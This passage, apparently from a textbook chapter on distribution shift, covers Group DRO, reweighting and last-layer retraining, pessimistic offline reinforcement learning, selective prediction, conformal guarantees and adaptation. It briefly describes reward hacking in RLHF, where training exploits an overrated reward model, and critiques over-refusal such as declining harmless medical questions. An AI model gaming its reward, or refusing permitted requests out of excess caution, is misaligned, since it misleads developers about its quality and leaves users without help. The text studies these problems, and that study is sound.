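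Both networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly, with at least 99.9% accuracy in every group. When every example has a loss near zero, so does every group, and the largest group loss can hardly get smaller. The ERM solution is then also close to optimal for Group DRO, and the group weights barely change. The weakness shows up only on new images, because a network can classify 1,387 blond men correctly by memorizing them, without learning to recognize blond hair on men in general.

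Sagawa and colleagues therefore applied stronger regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. On CelebA, they raised the usual penalty on large parameter values a thousandfold. Neither network could now classify every training image correctly, so the training objective determined which groups had the errors. ERM had high average accuracy but classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 93.4% for Group DRO. Without memorization, worst-group test accuracy was close to these figures, at 37.8% and 86.7%.

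Stopping training early had a similar effect and gave Group DRO its best worst-group accuracy in this comparison, 88.3%. Its average accuracy was 91.8%, about three points lower than without early stopping. Regularization alone does not protect small groups, since the worst-group accuracy of ERM on CelebA fell to 25.0% with early stopping.

Small groups are also easier to memorize, so their training loss predicts their test loss less reliably. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group gains weight even when its training loss is already low. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to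 93.7%. At C = 4 the correction was too strong, and small groups did better at the expense of large ones.

### Training with fewer group labels

Labeling the group of every training example can cost more than the original labels. For online comments, someone has to record every identity that each comment mentions. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, uses the mistakes of an ordinary model as a substitute:

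1. Train a model with ERM, and stop before it fits all of the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add copies of these examples to the training set, so that each appears λ times.
4. Train a new model with ERM on the enlarged set.

The first model tends to learn the spurious correlation, so its mistakes are often examples where that correlation doesn't hold. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These made up about 19% of its mistakes, compared with about 1% of the training data.

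| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction. Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was about four points below the best method's on each dataset.

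CVaR training also emphasizes examples with a high loss, but it reselects them at every step. Liu and colleagues tested whether this explains its weaker results by updating the list of mistakes during the second training run. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed example with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the method works by changing the balance between groups rather than by finding especially informative examples. Like CVaR, the method is vulnerable to noisy data, because mislabeled examples are likely to look like mistakes and can fill the list.

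Just Train Twice still needs group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time, λ and other settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than for ERM with group labels in the validation set. A small number of labels can be enough, though. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled validation images worked as well as the full set of about 1,200, but halving the 119 reduced worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

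Another option is to predict the missing group labels. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) train a classifier on a few group-labeled images and use it to estimate the probability that each training image belongs to each group. An image with both land and water in the background can then count partly towards two groups. On CelebA, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 group-labeled images, compared with 88.7% for Group DRO with more than 180,000.

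### Retraining only the last layer

Most neural classifiers turn an input into a list of features and then combine them in a final linear layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested which part causes the errors on Waterbirds. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised an ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had learned what the birds look like, but they gave the background too much weight.

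In a simple example, a model has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes (bird + 2 × background), a landbird on water scores −1 + 2 = 1, and the model classifies it as a waterbird. If the last layer instead computes (2 × bird + 0.2 × background) from the same features, the score is −2 + 0.2 = −1.8, and the model correctly classifies it as a landbird.

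Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features of an ERM network and uses ordinary logistic regression to fit a new last layer to a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. These examples should not come from the network's original training data, because reusing that data gave significantly worse results. The method matched or outperformed the best existing methods on benchmarks of spurious correlations. On large networks trained on ImageNet, it also reduced reliance on background and texture after a few minutes of training on one GPU.

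The method can't recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy, but it could once 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

Networks may also lose useful information before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) selects features from all layers before retraining and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which includes medical data, finds that retraining the last layer can help the worst group but leaves the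 model susceptible to spurious correlations.

Earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were an imbalanced part of the training set, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The largest group would determine where that point lies, and held-out examples, which don't collapse, might correct the resulting bias. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on any of four benchmarks.

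The gains from retraining the last layer instead seemed to come from a better balance between groups in the held-out data. Retraining was no better than ERM when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the groups were better balanced.

Hill and colleagues found that two variants that retrain without group labels also work mainly by improving this balance. One equalizes the classes. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training images, and their share rises to 2.9% if a developer discards images without blond hair until the two classes are the same size. The other variant gives more weight to examples that the ERM model gets wrong, which tend to come from small groups. For a developer with a limited labeling budget, a balanced held-out set is therefore likely to matter more than the choice of retraining method.

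### Balancing the data instead

If balance explains so much, balancing the training data and using ERM may be enough. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Their simplest method discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

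| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| ERM, classes sampled equally | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| ERM, groups cut to equal size | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
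| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Cutting the groups to equal size comes within two points of Group DRO's average worst-group accuracy, and training is about seven times faster. On the three datasets other than MultiNLI, its average worst-group accuracy is slightly higher than Group DRO's, at 82.2% compared with 81.3%.

MultiNLI shows when Group DRO can be worth using. Balancing corrects for differences in group size, but a large group can be harder than a small one. Group DRO instead gives more weight to groups with higher loss. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that giving small groups more weight did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, because the model fitted the rarest group at the expense of the others.

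ERM did surprisingly well in tests by Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Its reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues' standard training to 85.5% in these tests. Much of the apparent benefit of a complicated method can therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. Just Train Twice, for example, gained an average of 16 points over ERM in its original tests but less than one point in these.

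Group labels are most valuable in the validation set, so a developer who can label only a few hundred examples by group should put those there first. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, the average result fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for groups of equal size. They recommend trying subsampling before anything more complicated, since it is fast and remains stable during long training.

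### New domains: WILDS and DomainBed

The results so far concern groups that appear in the training data, but WILDS also includes hospitals, cameras and laboratory batches that are absent from it. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with Group DRO and two methods designed to make a model less dependent on the domain, CORAL and invariant risk minimization (IRM). CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. IRM penalizes features for which the best final layer differs between domains.

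| Task | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Animal species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumors | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Biological activity of molecules | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellite images (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
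| Star ratings of reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but scored below ERM on all nine other datasets. Some of these differences, such as those on tumors and reviews, are within the variation between training runs, but others, such as the seven-point drop on animal species, are larger. Of the 25 results for the three methods on these nine datasets, only one, for CORAL on animal species, was better than ERM.

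The dataset of toxic comments is the only one whose test groups all appear in training, so it fits Group DRO's assumption that deployment data are a mixture of known groups. But much of Group DRO's gain on this dataset may come from balancing the training data. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on it to their implementation's more frequent sampling of smaller groups. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and harmless comments does about as well there as Group DRO.

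A new hospital lies outside the uncertainty set. On the tumor images, Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest loss. That helps with a new hospital only if both hospitals are hard for the same reason. If the training hospital's loss is high only because its slides are blurred or its labels are unreliable, the model loses accuracy elsewhere with no useful gain.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found much the same on seven other image datasets. Its testbed, DomainBed, compares nine algorithms under identical conditions, holding out each domain in turn for testing. The comparison involved training 45,900 networks. When settings were chosen using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, Group DRO 65.5%, and CORAL, the best algorithm, 67.2%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any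 of the three methods tested for choosing settings.

About three quarters of Group DRO's shortfall comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Their scores were within a point of each other on most of the other datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM models also outperformed the best published results on four standard datasets. They suspect that larger networks, careful tuning and varied alterations of the training images were responsible, and they acknowledge that the same techniques might also improve competing methods.

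On Colored MNIST, one of the datasets in DomainBed, the results depended heavily on which data the researchers used to choose settings. The color of a handwritten digit predicts its label in this dataset, but the relation differs between domains. IRM, which was designed for such problems, scored 51.8% when the researchers chose settings on the training domains, about the same as ERM. When they could use validation data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could thus produce a better model, but the researchers could not identify it using only the training domains.

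### Pretrained models

Developers now often start from a large pretrained model, and retraining all of it with a worst-case objective takes a lot of compute. The success of last-layer retraining suggests that changing a small part of the model may be enough. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) applies this idea to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model.

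TabPFN compares a new row with each labeled row in its context and predicts by a weighted vote, in which the most similar rows have the most influence. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, a median of 97% of the weight went to rows from the same group when the new row came from a large group, but only 23% did when it came from a small one. The predictions for the small groups therefore depended mostly on rows from the large ones.

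Kim and colleagues cluster the training rows of each class by the model's internal features, treat the clusters as groups, and train with the Group DRO objective. Training changes only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that set the influence of each labeled row. In the simulation, the share of weight from small-group rows that went to their own group rose from 23% to 56%.

On five tabular datasets, including one about credit card defaults, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6% without group labels for training or choosing settings. Ordinary training of the same 8,320 parameters gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the objective. Applying Group DRO to the whole model gave 69.0% and took about ten times as long. These results fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a model may already have useful features but combine them badly. Some of the gain may again come from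 balance, since every cluster belongs to a single class and the objective also protects rare classes as a result.

The gains were smaller on census data about incomes. Within three US states, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, but in Massachusetts, where the original model already did fairly well on every group, it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. A developer without group labels would not notice such a loss, so labeling a small test set by group is worthwhile even when the training method doesn't require group labels.

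## Pessimism in use: avoiding, abstaining and asking for help

Pessimism can also govern how a system acts. The system can avoid actions with uncertain results, decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or hand a case to a person. Avoidance matters most for systems that learn from records of someone else's decisions, because the records don't show what other actions would have led to.

### Why policies learned from records fail

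Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target that combines one recorded step with a later estimate:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every possible action in s′, including actions nobody tried. For those actions Q is a guess, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high.

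Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.54 too high on average. The target carries this error back to the previous step, where taking another maximum adds more error. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.99, the total error grows to about 150. An agent that can experiment soon tries the overrated action and corrects its estimate, which an agent that has only records cannot do.

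*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured how much value functions overestimate a policy's value, using records of a simulated one-legged robot. A standard precaution is to train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset, this still overestimated the policy's value by 3.7 million with two functions and by about 24,000 with twenty. The resulting policies can be useless even when the data are excellent. On records of an expert policy, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, scored 0.7 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Imitating the recorded actions scored 109.0.

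### Lowering values and penalizing uncertainty

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a term to the training objective that lowers the value of unfamiliar actions:

minimize over Q the average of α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ · [Q(s, a_rec) − target]².

Here a_rec is the recorded action, and α sets the degree of caution. The squared term is the ordinary training loss. The logarithm is close to the highest value of any action in state s, so minimizing it lowers the value of whichever action currently looks best. The subtracted term raises the value of the recorded action.

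If a recorded action has a value of 5 and an untried one has a value of 8, the logarithm is about 8.05 and the extra term is 3.05α. Training on this term pushes the untried action's value down and the recorded action's value up. The squared error keeps the recorded action's value near its target, but no data constrain the untried action's value, so it can fall below the recorded one. When the recorded action already has by far the highest value, the term's upward and downward pushes nearly cancel.

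CQL's estimate was 43 too low on the dataset where two value functions overestimated by 3.7 million. On a mixture of expert and random records, CQL scored 110.5, while imitation, which copies the bad actions along with the good ones, scored 10.1. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the estimated value of a policy at or below its true value for tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general.

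The other remedy is MOPO's reward penalty, λu(s, a), where u estimates the error of a learned model of the environment. If u is never too small, Yu and colleagues prove that the true return of the learned policy is at least

max over π of [return(π) − 2λ · ε(π)],

where ε(π) is the total estimated error that policy π meets. For example, with λ = 1, a policy with a return of 100 and a total error of 5 guarantees at least 90. A better policy with a return of 120 and a total error of 20 guarantees only 80. The learned policy must therefore earn at least 90, even if it is neither of these two.

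MOPO can learn tasks that nobody recorded because it can go beyond the data where its model seems reliable. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favor jumping. The best recorded run had a total reward of 1,809 under the new definition. MOPO's policy reached 4,017, compared with 2,971 for a similar method without a penalty and 1,070 for the best method that stayed close to the recorded actions. The penalty can also hurt performance. On a mixture of expert and mediocre records of the one-legged robot, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for imitation.

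*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) connects this family of methods to DRO by showing that many of them amount to planning for the worst environment in an uncertainty set. Agents that can experiment are usually advised to do the reverse and overrate uncertain actions, because trying them produces information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic agent will avoid regions that the data covers poorly, even if their true value is high. But it also needs much less from the data. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data covers well, whereas ordinary estimates require good coverage of every policy.

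Excess caution is still a concern. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) build targets from several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the records. They report less underestimation and consistently better results than single-step methods on a standard benchmark.

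### The drawer-closing robot

In Finn's slides, a robot that learned from recorded data succeeded 0% of the time without pessimism and 76% of the time with it. Both figures match the experiment in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020). A robot arm had to find the handle of an open drawer in a cluttered desk and push the drawer shut, using only images from an overhead camera. It trained on 1,000 existing recordings, most of which showed exploration unrelated to the task. The researchers labeled 200 images by hand as "open" or "closed" and trained a classifier on them to supply the reward.

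LOMPO applies the idea behind MOPO to images. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, trains several models to predict how these numbers change, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when their predictions differ. In 25 trials, a robot arm using LOMPO pushed a drawer in 24 times and closed it completely 19 times (76%). Three other methods, including a similar one without the penalty, never succeeded.

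With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for LOMPO's success rate runs from about 57% to 89%, far above zero. How much the penalty contributes depends on the task. In simulation, using varied records, LOMPO scored 82.8 at turning a pen with a robotic hand, while the unpenalized method scored 5.2. At turning a screw, their scores were nearly equal, at 71.8 and 72.4. On a door-opening task with only expert records, LOMPO scored 0 and imitation scored 97.4. The researchers explain that it is hard to learn a model of the environment from such narrow data.

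The researchers suspect that the arm sometimes left the drawer slightly open because the classifier already labelled it closed. A penalty for uncertainty about how the drawer moves cannot correct this kind of mistake, because the error is in the reward.

### Unreliable rewards in language-model training

Errors in the reward are a central problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to get a high predicted reward. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Training then favors answers that the reward model overrates, much as offline reinforcement learning favors overrated actions.

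In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied this effect with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, the gold score first rose as the language model moved away from its starting point and then fell. The usual safeguard is to penalize the distance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as

maximize over π the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

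where r is the predicted reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is usually the model from which training started. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is under π than under π_ref. An answer that has become 100 times as likely contributes about 4.6 to this average.

This penalty uses distance as a sign of error, although some distant answers are good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. The method samples 64 answers to a prompt, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and trains the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer. The reward model is also trained to predict the human preferences in the data, so it mainly lowers scores that those preferences don't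 support.

They tested this on summaries of online posts, using a language model with one billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
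| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The starting model won 25.6% of comparisons, so training on the ordinary reward without a KL penalty made it much worse. The pessimistic reward prevented this collapse even though the model moved far from its starting point. It outperformed the standard method by only 0.6 points, so the experiment is better evidence that a pessimistic reward can replace the KL penalty than that it produces better summaries.

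Another approach uses several reward models and trusts a score less when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the cautious reward

r̃ = −κ · log(average of exp(−r/κ)),

where the average covers the plausible rewards for an answer. If two reward models give an answer 8 and 2, the mean is 5, but the cautious reward is about 4.6 for κ = 10 and 2.7 for κ = 1. An answer that both models score at 5 keeps its 5.

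Too much caution can be worse than none. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared methods by the highest gain each reached on a reward model not used in training. The ordinary algorithms PPO and GRPO gained 1.20 and 1.27. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between reward models gave 1.00, and training for the worst plausible reward gave 0.79.

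The paper's own method, which gained 1.43, minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best policy for the true reward function. Suppose a bold answer is worth 10 or 4, depending on which of two reward functions is right, and a safe answer is worth 5 either way. Worst-case training picks the safe answer because its lowest value is 5, compared with 4 for the bold one. Minimizing worst-case regret picks the bold answer because it could lose at most 1 point compared with the safe one, while the safe answer could lose 5.

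The experiment used a small language model of half a billion parameters, and another reward model, rather than people, judged the results. The comparison also takes each method at its peak, which a developer can find only with a reliable outside measure. Developers need such a measure in any case. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing on a reward model alone. The reward kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Their remedy uses a language model to periodically read the answers and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. They also note that the field has moved towards rewards based on checks a program can perform, such as whether an answer is correct, and that these rewards can sustain much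 longer training.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a cautious classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers the other cases to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate is measured only on those cases.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 cases into 600 with high confidence, 300 with medium and 100 with low, with error rates of 1%, 10% and 40% respectively. Each referral counts as a loss of 1 unit and each error as a loss of 20.

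| Cases the model answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total cost if people are always right | Total cost if people err on 10% of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| High and medium confidence | 90% | 4.0% | 820 | 1,020 |
| High confidence only | 60% | 1.0% | 520 | 1,320 |

If people are always right, a referral is worthwhile whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 5%, so the model should answer only the high-confidence cases. If people are wrong on 10% of referrals, they do no better than the model on medium-confidence cases, so referring those cases only adds cost. The threshold should therefore depend on how well people do on the cases they would receive.

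A shift can upset this arrangement in two ways. At a new hospital, the model might have high confidence in only 200 of 1,000 cases. If its confidence is still accurate, the error rate among its answers stays at 1%, but people have to handle 800 cases instead of 400. Alternatively, the model might have high confidence in 700 cases and be wrong on 10% of them. Referrals would fall from 400 to 300 while errors rose from 6 to 70, which would look like an improvement to an operator who watched only the workload.

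A classifier can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs because it measures which class fits better, not whether any class fits well. In the earlier example of two bell curves centered at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the classifier's odds for the positive class is 4x. At x = 2, the center of the positive examples, the odds are about 3,000 to 1. At x = 10, eight standard deviations from the nearest center, they exceed 10¹⁷ to 1, although the training data contain practically no such inputs. The last layer of a neural network can behave in the same way.

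In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2025), Plaut, Khanh and Trinh found that the probabilities of pretrained language models match their accuracy well, but that further training to make them chatbots breaks this match. Answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be correct. A threshold for abstaining can therefore still be useful, but the developer has to set it with labeled examples instead of assuming that a probability of 95% means 95% accuracy.

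### Conformal guarantees after a shift

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%:

1. Set aside labeled cases that the model did not train on, for example 99 of them.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the threshold.
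4. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.35 for bronchitis and 0.10 for neither, the set would contain pneumonia and bronchitis. The system could act when the set has a single label and otherwise refer the case to a doctor.

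The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. But 90% is an average over all cases, and the rate can be lower for a small group of patients or among the cases where the set has only one label.

After a shift, the new score no longer has an equal chance of taking each rank. If the correct labels now tend to get lower probabilities, the old threshold may exclude 30% of them instead of 10%. There are several repairs, each with its own requirements:

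- Under covariate shift, the operator can weight each of the old cases by q(x)/p(x), with the same limits as importance weighting in training. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of label frequencies instead.
- If the shift can change the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, aiming for 95% still guarantees 90%. The developer has to justify that limit, as with any uncertainty set.
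- Fresh labeled cases from deployment restore the original guarantee, as long as the distribution then stays stable.
- If the correct label arrives after each prediction, the operator can keep adjusting the target error rate, for instance lowering it by 0.9 points after a miss and raising it by 0.1 points after a success. These changes balance when 10% of the sets miss. The guarantee concerns the long run, so many misses in a bad month can offset excessive caution in other months.

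None of these repairs can detect a concept shift from inputs alone, so only the last two can respond to one the developer did not anticipate.

Training can cause a distribution shift that breaks a statistical guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, and reports less reward hacking than with standard training. But the language model's answers change during training, so the uncertainty estimates also need checking against its latest answers.

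### The argument for general caution

A research agenda on AI safety through generalization and caution extends these ideas from single predictions to the overall behavior of AI systems. Its premise is that developers would probably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if a released system behaves badly, a likely reason is that its situation has changed. In a general setting, no training set can include every situation, partly because the world keeps changing, so such shifts are inevitable.

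Better generalization can't resolve every case, because the training data may not determine the right action. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients. If it later finds a vase in the way, its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase is bad, good or irrelevant. Constant supervision could prevent a mistake, but people are too few and often too slow to check every action, and an AI supervisor may also fail in unfamiliar situations. The proposed solution is a system that recognizes such situations itself, then asks for help or takes a safe fallback action.

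The argument doesn't cover failures that were present in training, or harm that arises when systems that are each safe alone interact. It is also weaker for narrow tasks. For example, a factory can prevent some shifts by controlling the lighting and camera position for a model that inspects parts.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that could make irreversible mistakes but can ask a mentor for help. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's over time while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. The result describes the long run, so the agent may need a lot of help at first.

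Language-model agents can benefit from a much simpler change, an instruction that they can quit, and should if they cannot rule out harmful consequences. When Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) added this instruction in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

### What caution costs

Recognizing unfamiliar situations is difficult, especially when they look ordinary. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trains on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so it can learn to run to the wall instead of collecting the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the images still look familiar. Tu Trinh, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues found that in this setting, sophisticated detectors of out-of-distribution inputs did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level. This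 rule works only because a failed attempt does no lasting harm, so it wouldn't suit a surgical robot, which can't wait for signs that it has been pursuing the wrong goal.

Even a good detector can create a lot of work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. Reviewers then receive 585 requests, of which only 90 concern unfamiliar cases, and the other 10 unfamiliar cases go unreviewed. At two minutes per request, the reviews take almost 20 hours. If reviewers start approving requests without reading them because most are unnecessary, the requests still cause delays but no longer provide any protection.

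Declining to answer or act can also do harm. A chatbot that declines a harmless medical question may leave someone without useful information, and a car that stops in a fast lane because it sees something unfamiliar can cause an accident. Unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to stop, since some shifts do no harm and some, like the shift in adult incomes described earlier, even raise accuracy. A better rule is to consider how likely an error is, how much damage it would do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent might try an unfamiliar way of sorting files if it has a backup, but ask before deleting the only copy.

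Developers can estimate these drawbacks before release by testing the complete system, including the people who will answer its requests, on held-out domains. They should count harmful errors and unnecessary refusals, and measure how much time people spend per case and how long the system waits for an answer, because the fallback action has to be safe for that whole wait.

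## Adaptation: adjusting a model to the data it meets

A cautious system hands unfamiliar cases to people, whereas adaptation is meant to make the model more accurate on them. Methods range from changing a few internal averages, which requires no labels, to retraining the network on labeled examples from the new domain. Methods that change more can correct larger shifts, but they can also do more damage.

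### Recomputing normalization statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which keep each internal feature on a standard scale. Such a layer turns a feature value z into

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learned in training. In use, an ordinary model keeps the μ and σ of its training data. If fog or a new camera changes the feature's typical values, the later layers receive numbers outside the range they learned to handle.

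Normalization-based adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of inputs. Suppose a feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. Leaving γ and β aside, normalizing with those statistics keeps a value of 5 at 5, which the later layers would almost never have received in training. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the new batch, normalizing with the batch statistics turns the same value into (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is well within the usual range. The method needs no labels and changes none of the learned weights.

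This method assumes that the statistics changed because of the shift, not a different mix of classes. Suppose a feature averages 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In an even mix, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 2.24, so a typical dog has a normalized value of 0.89 and a typical cat −0.89. In a batch that contains only dogs, the mean is 4 and a typical dog has a normalized value of 0, halfway between the two classes. A network that relied on this feature alone would label about half of these dogs as cats.

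### Minimizing entropy

Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, recomputes the statistics in the same way and then adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. Its loss for a batch of B inputs is their average entropy,

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ_c p_c(xᵢ) log p_c(xᵢ),

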